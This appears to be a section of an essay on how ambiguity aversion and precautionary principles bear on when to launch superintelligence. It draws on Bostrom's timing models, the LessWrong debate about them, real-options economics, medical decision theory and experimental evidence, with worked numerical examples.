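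The death rate before the launch might also rise. Bostrom suggests that systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make bioweapons, enable swarms of armed drones or help to start a major war. He thinks that if the death rate changes sharply around that time, it is more likely to rise than fall. Doubling the death rate to one in 20 shortens the best delay, though he calls the effect fairly modest. In one scenario, where safety research speeds up once the system exists, the best delay for a launch with an 80% risk falls from 6.3 years to 2.6.

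These averages cover people whose interests conflict. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He also argues that a planner who gives extra weight to the worst off should choose an earlier date. The view that years beyond about seventy add little to a life would justify a much longer delay, but he rejects it because superintelligence could remove the ill health that makes old age unattractive.

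### What a pessimist can take from these results

The effect of the death rate is the result that best supports moving early under ambiguity aversion. In the basic model, doubling the rate raises the acceptable risk from 19% to 32% and cuts the delay for a 50% risk from 9.4 years to 4.3. A maxmin planner who thinks the death rate might double has to plan as if it will.

Pessimism about safety research also favors launching early more strongly here than in Binder's example, because so many people die of ordinary causes during each year of waiting. Suppose that the risk today is 50% and that research might cut it by anything from 1% to 10% a year. The maxmin planner assumes 1% and launches today. This result is uncomfortable because the planner accepts a 50% chance that everyone dies on the grounds that research isn't guaranteed to work.

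Other pessimistic assumptions favor waiting. If the risk today might be 80% instead of 50%, the delay grows from 9.4 to 13.8 years. A planner can also be pessimistic about V. If a successful launch might give people only 60 years of life instead of 1,400, the acceptable risk drops from 19% to about 6%, and a planner facing a 50% risk should wait more than 19 years. Because no one has lived even to 150, a planner who dislikes unknown probabilities can't safely assume the longer figure.

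A pessimist may find the best reasons to move early outside the formulas, in Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong. AI development might move underground or to less careful countries. A national security exemption might shift the work from civilian laboratories to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. In the model, k could be negative, meaning that a launch would get more dangerous with time. If k is zero or less, the hope of a safer launch can't justify waiting, though it may still be best never to launch.

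A commenter on the paper objected that items on this list describe failed pauses, and that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms and last until experts agreed that the system was safe. That is true, but a planner can only attempt a pause and does not know whether it will succeed. The chance of success is therefore another unknown probability that comes with waiting.

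### How readers received the paper

Bostrom posted the paper in February 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. Many of the comments were critical, mostly of the decision to count only people who are already alive.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, thought this was no better than analyzing what a person should do if they wanted to avoid death and did not care who they killed. He pointed out that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have gambled the whole species on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom had already told another reader that he would not endorse the restriction all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. He replied to Habryka that working out what different moral positions imply can be worthwhile, and that governments act more as if they care about their living citizens than as if they give equal weight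 to everyone who might ever exist.

Habryka accepted that governments care less about future people, but answered that this is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. I think he is right, and the difference greatly affects the launch date. Another commenter reran Bostrom's basic model, assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and by my calculation the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. If people would give up half of their life expectancy, the delay was at least 28 years in every case.

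The argument for a very early launch has a serious weakness. In the basic model, life expectancy changes slowly around the best launch date, so even mild concern for future people can add a decade to the delay.

The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that living people want more than years of healthy life. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for one's children favors a later launch but concern for one's parents favors an earlier one. He agreed that a wish for the world not to end would matter, but said it belonged in an analysis of extinction risk, which he had left for possible future work.

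Another objection concerned the high risks accepted in Bostrom's models. He notes that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. One reader observed that the simplest model would then justify killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. If people also care about future generations, a 97% risk of killing everyone is even worse than killing 97% of people, because the survivors could at least rebuild. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk acceptable would be highly misleading. He also thought that deliberately killing people by lottery might differ morally from allowing technology to progress.

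Some readers thought the paper neglected other ways of extending life. One complained that Bostrom admits a breakthrough against aging would justify a much longer delay but never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom offered no figure but noted that progress on longevity has been slow so far. Unlike a neutral planner, a maxmin planner doesn't need that estimate, because the least favorable assumption about waiting is that no breakthrough comes.

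A pessimist will find it harder to dismiss fates worse than death. A commenter argued that a launch could leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, an outcome missing from Bostrom's models. If that could happen, the 97% cutoff no longer holds, even for people who care only about themselves.

Bostrom states that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But he sums up a possible practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast progress toward the capability followed by a short pause before full deployment. In Häggström's view, the restriction to living people lets Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation as the mere output of a calculation, even though Bostrom chose which calculation to publish first.

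### Why standing still may be unsafe

Counting future people does not automatically favor delay. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner observe in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that earlier work on growth and catastrophe mostly treats stagnation as perfectly safe. Growiec and Prettner, for example, treat a world without an AI takeover this way. But if any dangerous technology already exists, a society that stops developing stays exposed to it.

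An earlier draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), sets out the basic argument. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the yearly chance of catastrophe at that level, which is always above zero. The chance that humanity survives forever is exp(−X), where X is the total hazard over all future time. Since technology passes through each level once, X can be added up over levels instead of years:

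X = ∫ δ(A)/(dA/dt) dA.

The term dA/dt is the speed of progress. Faster progress means less time at each level, and so less total hazard. For example, suppose a dangerous range of technology levels carries a hazard of 0.2% a year and takes 100 years to cross at the present speed. Humanity then has about an 82% chance of getting through it. At twice the speed, the crossing takes 50 years and the chance is about 90%.

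If progress stops forever, catastrophe is certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining that a shock returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the dangers of biotechnology again, and after enough repetitions, one would presumably end in disaster.

Growth can also lower the hazard through wealth. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they become willing to pay more for safety. If this effect is strong enough, the hazard first rises with technology and then falls, even when each new technology is dangerous. Because growth makes people safer sooner in these ways, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

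The argument is weaker for dangers that come from developing something new. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, running them all sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, while stopping for good would avoid the risk from later ones. Faster growth raises this kind of risk if ten experiments in one year are more dangerous than the same ten spread over a decade. That could happen if, for instance, developers have no time to learn from one result before trying the next. *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper, quotes its concession that the safest growth rate may then be limited, though it stays above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk.

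These results do not directly support building AI faster. The basic argument concerns a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where dangerous technology speeds up but protective measures improve on a fixed schedule, and a large enough acceleration reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. A race to build superintelligence could easily resemble this example, with AI capabilities advancing faster than safety work.

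The basic argument also assumes that technology will eventually make the world safe. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. A planner who uses the maxmin rule and includes this possibility must score every growth rate at zero, so the rule does not rank them. The smooth ambiguity model still favors balanced growth, because it improves the odds of survival if safety is attainable and has no effect otherwise.

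### Whether delay is the default

Much of the debate treats delay as the cautious default and asks whether the benefits of AI justify departing from it. In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter disagreed, arguing that a pause would gravely harm billions of people by holding up medical progress. Another answered that a late cure is a forgone benefit, not a harm. The first commenter compared a government that stops AI companies from advancing medicine to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. The distinction between a harm and a forgone benefit may matter for blame, but in the timing models a death counts the same whatever its cause. The maxmin rule has no default either, since it scores every option by its own worst case.

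A more radical challenge is to the assumption, behind the usual case for delay, that extinction caused by AI would destroy nearly all future value. An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilization, but AI systems that replaced humanity could carry it on, and if they were conscious, their lives might matter as much as ours. The main victims would then be the people alive today, who also stand to gain the most from an early launch. On this view, anyone who wants to delay for the sake of the far future must show that an AI civilization would be worth less than a human one, or admit to preferring the human species.

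Critics reply that AI systems would probably not care about the things people value. Supporters answer that nobody has good evidence either way, so the uncertainty is symmetrical. That answer may satisfy a planner who is neutral toward ambiguity, but not one who is averse to it. An averse planner gives extra weight to the possibility that the successors would feel nothing, and so has a reason to preserve humanity that does not depend on favoring humans.

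## The view that the direction depends on where the ambiguity lies

In Binder's model, fear of a high launch risk lengthens the best delay, while fear of a high background hazard shortens it. Ambiguity aversion can therefore support either waiting or moving early, depending on which danger is ambiguous. Economists found the same split in more ordinary decisions in the early 2000s, and Miao and Wang explained it with a general result about irreversible choices.

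### Job offers and factories

The split appeared in two papers by Nishimura and Ozaki. One of them, *Search under the Knightian Uncertainty* (2001), models an unemployed worker who receives wage offers and has to decide when to stop looking. The lowest offer the worker would accept is the reservation wage. More risk, meaning a wider spread of wages around the same average, raises the reservation wage, because the worker can turn down bad offers and wait for good ones. More ambiguity about the wages lowers it, because a worker who fears that future offers will be poor is more willing to take the current one.

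A year later, in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, Nishimura and Ozaki (2002) found the opposite for a firm that owns a patent and can choose when to build the factory that would use it. The firm follows the maxmin rule and cannot recover the cost of the factory. They begin with two periods. The firm can build now, or wait a year and build only if there is a boom.

Take some invented figures and ignore interest. The factory costs 100 and would earn 35 this year. Next year it would earn 160 in a boom and 40 in a slump. If p is the chance of a boom, the two plans are worth:

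Build now: 35 − 100 + 40 + 120p = 120p − 25.
Wait: p × (160 − 100) = 60p.

If p is known to be one half, building now is worth 35 and waiting is worth 30, so the firm builds. If p could be as low as 0.3, building now is worth 11 and waiting is worth 18, so the firm waits. Pessimism lowers the value of both plans, but it lowers the value of building now by twice as much, because a firm that waits can avoid the slump by not building.

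In the full model, the factory runs forever and its profits fluctuate around a trend. Suppose the factory costs 100, the firm discounts the future at 10% a year, and profits have a volatility of 20% and an expected growth rate of 2%. Under Nishimura and Ozaki's formulas, the firm should build once profits reach about 14.5 a year. If the expected growth rate could be anywhere from 0% to 4%, the firm plans for 0% and waits until profits reach 15.6.

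Pessimism makes waiting less attractive, so the firm builds once the factory is worth 156 instead of waiting until it is worth 181. But pessimism also makes the firm value any given profit less, and this effect is larger.

Nishimura and Ozaki explained the contrast by whether acting ends or starts the uncertainty. A worker who accepts a job stops facing uncertainty about wages, while a firm that builds a factory starts facing uncertainty about profits. In both cases, someone who dislikes ambiguity times the decision to spend less time exposed to it.

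### Miao and Wang's result

Miao and Wang put both problems into one framework. In each period the decision maker either acts, which is irreversible, or waits and faces the same choice again. Let x be the current situation, Ω(x) the payoff from acting, π(x) the payoff from one period of waiting, and β the discount factor, which is the value today of one unit received next period. The value of the decision, F, satisfies

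F(x) = max{Ω(x), π(x) + β min E[F(x′)]},

where x′ is next period's situation and the minimum runs over all the probability distributions the decision maker considers possible.

Suppose first that acting ends the uncertainty, so that Ω(x) is known at the moment of choice. The value of waiting is a minimum over the set of distributions, so adding distributions can lower it but not raise it. The payoff from acting does not change, so more ambiguity can only bring the action forward.

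In their three-period example, an investor can pay 145 for a project that is worth 100 today. Its value rises or falls by 50% in each of the next two periods, to 150 or 50 in period 1 and to 225, 75 or 25 in period 2. The investor is risk-neutral, and the discount factor is very low, at 0.2.

If the chance of a rise is known to be one half, the investor works backward from the end:

In period 2, investing is profitable only if the project is worth 225, and the gain is then 225 − 145 = 80. In period 1, at a value of 150, investing gains 5, but waiting is worth 0.2 × ½ × 80 = 8. In period 0, investing loses 45, and waiting is worth 0.2 × ½ × 8 = 0.8.

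The investor therefore waits until period 2 and invests only if the value has risen twice. Now suppose that the chance of a rise is either one half or one quarter, and nobody knows which. A maxmin investor uses one quarter:

In period 1, at a value of 150, investing still gains 5, but waiting is worth only 0.2 × ¼ × 80 = 4. In period 0, waiting is worth 0.2 × ¼ × 5 = 0.25.

The value of the option falls from 0.8 to 0.25, and the investor invests in period 1 instead of period 2. At a value of 150, waiting is worth 16 times the chance of a rise, so the investor moves to period 1 only if that chance could be below 5/16, or about 31%. If the lowest possible chance were 40%, the option would lose about a third of its value, but the investor would still wait until period 2.

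The result changes when the payoff from acting is itself ambiguous. Suppose that doubt lowers the worst-case payoff from acting by d, whenever the action takes place. This reduces the value of acting now by d but the value of waiting by at most βd, because any later action is at least one period away and may never happen. The decision maker therefore waits longer. Miao and Wang prove this for the case in which ambiguity about waiting stays fixed.

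If the same unknown conditions govern both the wait and the payoff, there is no general answer to whether ambiguity aversion delays or accelerates action. Miao and Wang's Proposition 6 covers a special case where the investor sees a value of x each period, drawn independently from a distribution between a and b. The investor puts weight 1 − ε on this distribution and weight ε on the worst case, so a larger ε means more ambiguity. The investor acts, at cost I, once x reaches a threshold x*.

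If x is a one-off payoff, the threshold satisfies

x* − I = [β(1 − ε)/(1 − β)] × E[max(x − x*, 0)].

If x is this period's profit and more uncertain profits follow, it satisfies

x* + [β/(1 − β)] × [(1 − ε)E(x) + εa] − I = [β(1 − ε)/(1 − β)] × E[max(x − x*, 0)].

The left side of each equation is the gain from acting at the threshold, and the right side is the value of waiting for something better. With a one-off payoff, a larger ε reduces only the value of waiting, so the threshold falls and investment comes sooner. With a stream of profits, a larger ε reduces both, but the gain from acting falls by more, so the threshold rises and investment comes later.

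The two effects can differ greatly in size. Let x be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost of 50 for the one-off payoff or 500 for the stream. An investor with no doubts acts at a threshold of 76 in both cases. An ε of 10% lowers the one-off threshold to 75 but raises the stream threshold to 96. Above an ε of about 11%, the investor never buys the stream.

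If the investor is completely ignorant (an ε of 1), waiting for a better draw has no value, so the investor acts as soon as the worst-case benefits cover the cost. Miao and Wang point out that this is the simple textbook rule that option theory was meant to correct.

Nishimura and Ozaki's worker is in the one-off case, because the wage is known when the worker accepts it, and their firm is in the stream case. The effect of ambiguity in other applications depends on the same distinction. Asano (2008), in *Precautionary Principle and the Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy under Ambiguity*, found that ambiguity hastens environmental policy.

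### From firms to a launch

Another of Miao and Wang's applications resembles the AI case, though they do not discuss AI. A firm in a struggling business can stay, hoping that conditions improve, or leave for an outside opportunity. The firm leaves sooner if it becomes less sure about its own business, and later if it becomes less sure about the outside opportunity. If it becomes less sure about both, either effect can be stronger.

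A society that could launch superintelligence is in a similar position, because it faces the background hazard if it waits and the transition risk if it launches. The table applies this comparison to the four unknown quantities in the timing models.

| Unknown quantity | Affects a launch today | Affects a later launch | Effect of pessimism on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background hazard (λ) | no | yes | earlier |
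| Risk-reduction rate (k) | no | yes | either way |
| Transition risk today (r0) | yes | yes, but less | later |
| Post-transition value (V) | yes | yes | later, if years of life count |

The correspondence is imperfect. V matters in Bostrom's model but not in Binder's, and the entry for λ assumes that a successful launch removes the background hazard. If much of that hazard remained after launch, a high λ would also make launching less valuable, so fear of a high λ would be a weaker reason to hurry.

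Miao and Wang's investor also watches conditions change and reacts to them, while Binder's planner picks a date in advance and learns nothing before then. In Miao and Wang's exit problem, the outside opportunity remains equally ambiguous over time, but in Binder's model, safety research reduces both the launch risk and the ambiguity about it.

This last difference has a large effect on the delay. Suppose that λ is 0.5%, k is 10% and r0 is 20%, which gives a best delay of about 14 years. Now let the planner fear that the risk today is 30 percentage points higher. If research can reduce the extra risk like the rest, the delay grows to about 24 years. Suppose instead that the extra risk, c, is a part that no amount of research can remove. The planner should then launch when the removable part has fallen to

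λ(1 − c)/(λ + k),

which takes about 18 years. The total risk at launch is 33%. This second version is closer to Miao and Wang's exit problem, and it still favors waiting, but it adds less than 4 years where the other adds 9. People who think that the danger of superintelligence is both unknown and beyond the reach of research have a weaker argument for a temporary delay than those who expect research to work. They may have a stronger one for never launching.

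### A general condition

The smooth ambiguity model yields a condition that covers every row of the table. The derivation takes a few lines.

Suppose that the planner considers several models of the world and gives model i the weight wi. Let Pi(T) be the chance of a good outcome under model i if the launch happens at date T, and Pi′(T) the rate at which that chance changes as the launch moves later. A neutral planner maximizes the weighted average of the Pi(T), so at the neutral planner's best date

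Σ wi Pi′(T) = 0.

An extra year of waiting helps in some models and hurts in others, and at this date the gains and losses cancel. An ambiguity-averse planner maximizes the weighted average of φ(Pi(T)), where φ is concave. This score changes with the date at the rate

Σ wi φ′(Pi(T)) Pi′(T).

Because φ is concave, φ′ is larger where Pi is smaller, so the averse planner gives extra weight to whatever happens in the bad models. At the neutral planner's date this sum equals the covariance between φ′(Pi) and Pi′ across the models. If it is positive, the averse planner waits longer. If it is negative, the averse planner launches sooner. (This assumes that the score has a single peak.)

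Ambiguity aversion lengthens the delay when an extra year of waiting helps most in the models with the worst overall outcomes, and shortens it when the extra year hurts most in those models. With only two models, the ambiguity-averse planner waits longer if waiting brings the models' outcomes closer together.

The condition works in opposite directions in two examples, both with a k of 10%. In the first, r0 is known to be 20%, but λ is either 0.2% or 3%, with equal weight. A launch today has an 80% chance of a good outcome under both models. After four years of waiting, the chance is about 86% if λ is 0.2% and about 77% if it is 3%. Waiting widens the gap between the models and lowers the chance in the worse one, so aversion shortens the delay. The neutral planner waits about four years. The maxmin planner assumes a λ of 3% and accepts a launch risk of up to 0.03/0.13, or 23%. The current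 risk of 20% is below that limit, so this planner launches now.

In the second example λ is known to be 0.5%, but r0 is either 10% or 60%. A launch today has a 90% or a 40% chance of a good outcome, while after 20 years the chances are 89% and 83%. Waiting has brought the models together, mostly by helping in the worse one. The neutral planner uses the average r0 of 35%, and the maxmin planner uses 60%:

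Neutral: T* = 10 × ln(0.35 × 0.105/0.005) ≈ 20 years.
Maxmin: T* = 10 × ln(0.60 × 0.105/0.005) ≈ 25 years.

The smooth model's results fall between these. The table includes two versions, one in which φ is the square root, with a curvature of one half, and one with a curvature of 10.

| Planner | λ is 0.2% or 3%, r0 is 20% | r0 is 10% or 60%, λ is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.2 years | 19.9 years |
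| Smooth, square root | 3.9 years | 20.1 years |
| Smooth, curvature of 10 | 2.0 years | 21.8 years |
| Maxmin | none | 25.3 years |

Moderate ambiguity aversion barely moves the date in either example. The square root changes it by a few months at most, and even a curvature of 10 changes it by only about two years. Differences in the hazards matter far more. In the first example, a planner who knew λ was 0.2% would wait 23 years, and one who knew it was 3% would not wait at all.

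Extreme aversion moves the launch date further, but the effect on the chance of a good outcome is still modest. In the first example, launching at once instead of waiting four years raises that chance by about three percentage points in the bad case and lowers it by six in the good one. In the second, the maxmin planner's five extra years of waiting raise it from 83% to 84% if the launch risk is high and lower it from 89% to 87% if the risk is low.

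The first example also depends on a very high hazard of 3% a year, which is close to the ordinary death rate in Bostrom's model and far above Binder's 0.1% for human extinction. With a k of 10% and an r0 of 20%, the background hazard justifies an immediate launch only if λ could be 2.5% or more. If the highest plausible value were 0.5%, even a maxmin planner would wait about 14 years. Ambiguity about the background hazard can therefore lead to an immediate launch much more easily when the planner counts only the deaths of people now alive.

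The condition also explains why fear that k might be 2% instead of 10% lengthened the maxmin planner's delay to 72 years when λ was 0.1%, but led to an immediate launch when λ was 1%. Slow research gives a worse outcome at every launch date after today. But for roughly the first 20 years, an extra year of waiting helps more under fast research. After that it helps more under slow research, because fast research has already removed most of the risk. Aversion therefore lengthens the delay with the lower λ, where the neutral planner waits about 44 years, and shortens it with the higher λ, where the neutral planner waits only about 4.

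These examples all treat one or two numbers as uncertain and the rest as known. In reality all the numbers are uncertain, and a planner who is pessimistic about all of them has to work out which fear outweighs the others.

### Doubts about the disease and doubts about the cure

A version of the same result holds in medicine, which fits Bostrom's comparison of a launch to surgery. Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt (2013), in *Treatment decisions under ambiguity*, examined two standard problems. In the first, the doctor does not know how likely the patient is to be ill. In the second, the patient is certainly ill, but the doctor does not know how likely the treatment is to work. They found that ambiguity aversion makes the doctor more inclined to treat in the first problem and less inclined in the second.

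Sevim and Felder (2022), in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, attribute the difference to how far apart the possible results are. Treating a patient who may be ill works like insurance. It harms a healthy patient somewhat through side effects but helps a sick one a great deal, so the outcome depends less on the unknown chance of illness. Treating a patient who is certainly ill has the opposite effect, because the outcome is known without treatment but depends on the unknown chance of failure with it.

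For example, suppose health is scored from 0 to 100. A healthy patient scores 100 untreated and 90 treated, while a sick one scores 30 untreated and 70 treated. If the chance of illness is 10%, the expected score is 93 without treatment and 88 with it. If the chance is 25%, the expected scores are 82.5 and 85. A neutral doctor who finds both chances equally plausible does not treat, because the average is 87.75 without treatment and 86.5 with it. A maxmin doctor treats, because the worst expected score is 85 with treatment and 82.5 without it.

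Now suppose the patient is certainly ill and scores 50 untreated, 90 after a successful treatment and 0 after a failed one. The chance of failure is either 20% or 50%, so treatment has an expected score of either 72 or 45. The neutral doctor treats because the average of the two, 58.5, is more than 50, and the maxmin doctor does not because the lower one, 45, is less than 50.

Doubt about the background hazard is like doubt about a patient's diagnosis, because both concern how badly things will go without intervention. Doubt about the transition risk is like doubt about the treatment. Bostrom's heart patient faces both kinds of doubt, so the comparison with surgery does not by itself favor operating early. Someone who finds surgery a better comparison than Russian roulette still has to say which doubt is greater.

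Sevim and Felder add a third choice, a diagnostic test before the decision to treat. Doubt about the diagnosis makes testing more attractive to a doctor who would otherwise do nothing and less attractive to one who would otherwise treat immediately. Doubt about the treatment reverses both effects, making the doctor more cautious. They cannot say in general whether either kind of doubt widens or narrows the range of situations that call for a test, so their model does not imply that a doctor who dislikes ambiguity will order more tests.

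### How people behave when the odds are unknown

These results describe what an ambiguity-averse person should do. The evidence on whether people actually do it is mixed.

Asano, Okudaira and Sasaki (2014), in *An Experimental Test of a Search Model under Ambiguity*, tested the job-search result on 44 students at Osaka University. A computer offered each student a random number of points between 1 and 3,000. The student could accept and stop, or reject the offer for good and see another, for up to 20 rounds. In some games the students knew that every number was equally likely. In others they knew only the range, and the experimenters told them that the odds might change from round to round, so they could learn nothing from earlier offers.

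The students searched for an average of 6.81 rounds when they knew the odds and 5.63 when they did not, which agrees with the theory. The evidence for the theory's explanation is weaker. The experimenters also asked the students to state in advance the lowest offer they would accept in each round. Across all the students, these minimums were about the same whether or not the odds were known. Only the minority whose stated minimums matched their actual choices set lower minimums when the odds were unknown, by about 53 points.

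An experiment closer to the AI problem gave the opposite result. In *Willingness to Wait Under Risk and Ambiguity*, Della Seta, Gryglewicz and Kort (2013) had 76 students at Tilburg University play 30 rounds of a computer game and paid them based on one round chosen at random. Each round offered a project that cost €10 and was worth €9.80 at the start. Its value grew by about 3% a second, and the student could invest at any time and collect the difference between value and cost. But the opportunity could vanish at any moment, and the student would then earn nothing from that round.

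The chance that it would vanish was either high or low for the whole round, and the students did not know which. In this respect the game resembles a delay with an unknown λ. Waiting improves the payoff from acting but carries a hazard of unknown size, while acting brings a certain reward. The theory predicts that people who dislike ambiguity will invest sooner.

Each student played only one version of the game. The table gives the average project value at which the students in each group invested, adjusted for rounds in which the project vanished before they invested. The predictions assume a typical degree of risk aversion and, for the group with no information, the maxmin rule.

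| Group | Chance of vanishing, per second | What students knew about the odds of the high rate | Predicted value at investment | Average value at investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 5% or 10% | 50% | €13.94 | €13.61 |
| More risk | 4% or 11% | 50% | €15.68 | €15.48 |
| Mild ambiguity | 5% or 10% | between 20% and 80% | not given | €13.83 |
| Full ambiguity | 5% or 10% | nothing | €12.19 | €15.14 |

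Contrary to the prediction, students who knew nothing about the odds waited longer than the benchmark group, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). For mild ambiguity, the difference was small and could easily be chance (p = 0.355). The predictions for the two groups with known odds were very accurate, so the failed prediction under full ambiguity is hard to attribute to students misunderstanding the game.

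Della Seta and colleagues suggest two explanations. Experiments by Craig Fox and Amos Tversky found that ambiguity aversion appears mainly when people can compare an ambiguous option with a clear one, and these students saw only one version. The students may also have overreacted to good news. Each second the project survives is evidence that the rate is low, and people with only a vague starting opinion may give that evidence too much weight.

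Both explanations could also account for the different result in Osaka, where every student played with both known and unknown odds and the design left nothing to learn. Neither experiment can show which explanation is correct. If the second is correct, a society that gets through several years of delay unharmed might also become too confident that waiting is safe.

The third piece of evidence comes from employees' real decisions about when to exercise stock options, which let them buy their company's shares at a fixed price. Izhakian and Yermack (2014), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options*, analyzed 63,244 exercises by 19,192 employees at 3,006 American firms. They measured risk by how much a share's price varied from day to day. They measured ambiguity by how much the daily chance of a loss varied over the month, estimating each day's chance from prices at five-minute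 intervals.

Employees exercised later when risk was high and earlier when ambiguity was high, which is what the theory predicts if exercising ends the uncertainty. The effects are small. In an average month, employees exercised about 2.5% of the options they could have exercised. A one-standard-deviation increase in ambiguity raised this by 0.07 percentage points, and a one-standard-deviation increase in risk lowered it by 0.18.

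The sample is very large, but the measure of ambiguity is indirect. Izhakian and Yermack measured how unstable a share's behavior was and had no data on how sure the employees felt about the odds. An employee might sell when prices behave strangely for reasons unrelated to ambiguity aversion. The experiments are better evidence about motives because they control what people know, but they involve a few dozen students and small sums of money.

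None of this establishes when a planner should launch. The experiments test whether people have the preference assumed in the theorem, but the theorem holds whether or not they do. A preference also isn't a good basis for policy just because it is common. If the students in Tilburg waited because they overreacted to good news, a planner should avoid the same mistake.

The evidence is more useful to a planner who wants to act on the attitudes of the people affected. Such a planner cannot infer that the public is ambiguity-averse about timing from most people's preference for Ellsberg's urn with known odds. People's attitude to ambiguity may not carry over from a single bet to a decision about when to act, and it seems to depend on how the choice is presented. The evidence could also help predict what governments and companies will do, though people risking a few euros of their own may behave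 quite differently from officials risking other people's lives.

None of the three studies tested whether people wait longer when the result of acting is itself ambiguous, which is the half of Miao and Wang's result that supports delaying a launch. In both experiments the payoff from acting was certain, and an employee who exercises an option and sells the shares also ends up with a known sum. All three studies therefore concern the kind of ambiguity that should make people act sooner.

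## Whether precaution and ambiguity aversion are sound guides to timing

The results on job offers, factories and medical treatment describe what follows if a planner dislikes ambiguity, but they give no reason to dislike it. On the fourth view, a planner should not set the launch date based on that dislike or on the precautionary principle, a related and better-known idea in law and politics that is often summed up as "better safe than sorry".

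### Weak and strong precaution

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two standard versions. The weak one, from the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when serious or irreversible damage threatens. The strong one comes from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. It calls for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent.

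Under the weak version of the precautionary principle, a government cannot justify a launch merely by arguing that nobody has proved the danger. If it has another argument, it could accept the principle and still launch tomorrow. The strong version looks more likely to stop a launch.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because in the cases that matter every option creates a risk, including doing nothing. The principle forbids launching superintelligence, which could kill everyone, but it also forbids waiting, which leaves people exposed to disease, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The philosopher Neil Manson made a similar objection in 2002, arguing that, for all anyone knows, a precaution could itself lead to catastrophe in the long run.

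In a formal version of the precautionary principle by the philosopher Martin Peterson, the planner rejects every option that has any chance of an outcome below some fixed level. Every launch date carries some chance of extinction, and so does never launching, so the planner has no options left.

Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle is popular partly because habits of thought lead people to overlook some risks. People mind losses more than forgone gains, fear new dangers more than familiar ones, and tend to believe that nature is benign. These habits would make deaths from aging during a delay seem less important than deaths from a failed AI launch. They are a good reason to check the comparison, but they don't show that launching is safer.

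Defenders of the precautionary principle answer that Sunstein attacks a version hardly anyone holds. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and the economist Alan Randall points out that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel supports this with historical evidence that slow responses to new hazards have often done serious and lasting harm. Most supposed cases of excessive precaution, he argues, turned out to be inexpensive and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin.

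The answer works for saccharin but less well for superintelligence, where both delaying and proceeding carry severe dangers and a thirty-year delay is a far more drastic measure than a warning label. Randall accepts that a precaution should not raise the overall level of threat. To tell whether a delay would raise it, a planner has to compare the background hazard with the transition risk, and the principle includes no method for making that comparison.

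### Two precautionary rules, two dates

The maxmin rule avoids paralysis because it ranks options by their expected value under the least favorable probabilities, and one option nearly always scores higher. But many writers on precaution use a cruder rule, usually spelled "maximin", which compares the worst possible outcomes regardless of how probable they are. Extinction is the worst possible outcome of both launching and waiting, so the cruder rule gives a tie.

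Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret, a rule that takes some account of forgone benefits. For each possible state of the world, the planner works out how far each option falls short of the best one, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the earlier example, the background hazard λ is either 0.2% or 3% a year, the launch risk today is 20%, and research cuts that risk by 10% a year. A neutral planner waits about four years and a maxmin planner launches at once. A planner who minimizes the largest regret waits about six years, which gives a shortfall of about 5.6 percentage points under either value of λ.

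The two rules therefore recommend launch dates on opposite sides of the neutral date. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson rejects minimax regret because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case. Anyone who agrees has to accept that the precautionary choice in this example is to launch immediately.

### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend maximin by limiting its use. Drawing on John Rawls, he proposed four conditions for applying it: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin would guarantee, the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes, and all the outcomes under consideration are realistic. His everyday example is insurance, where the buyer pays a small sum to rule out a ruinous loss. These conditions are easy to check for AI, although Gardiner was not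 writing about it.

No one has reliable probabilities for the launch. Whether they exist for waiting depends on whose deaths the planner counts. Statisticians know the yearly death rate very well, so a planner who counts only people now alive has a good estimate of the main harm of delay, while one who cares about extinction has no such estimate.

Indifference to further gains divides people more sharply. The economist Jonathan Aldred takes this condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. A healthy young person who wants the world to go on much as it is might agree, and would lose little by waiting. A patient whose only hope is medicine developed after the launch would lose that hope. People who care about the distant future have a great deal to gain from a successful launch, but a delay only postpones most of that gain, so for them the condition may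 hold for a delay but not for a permanent ban.

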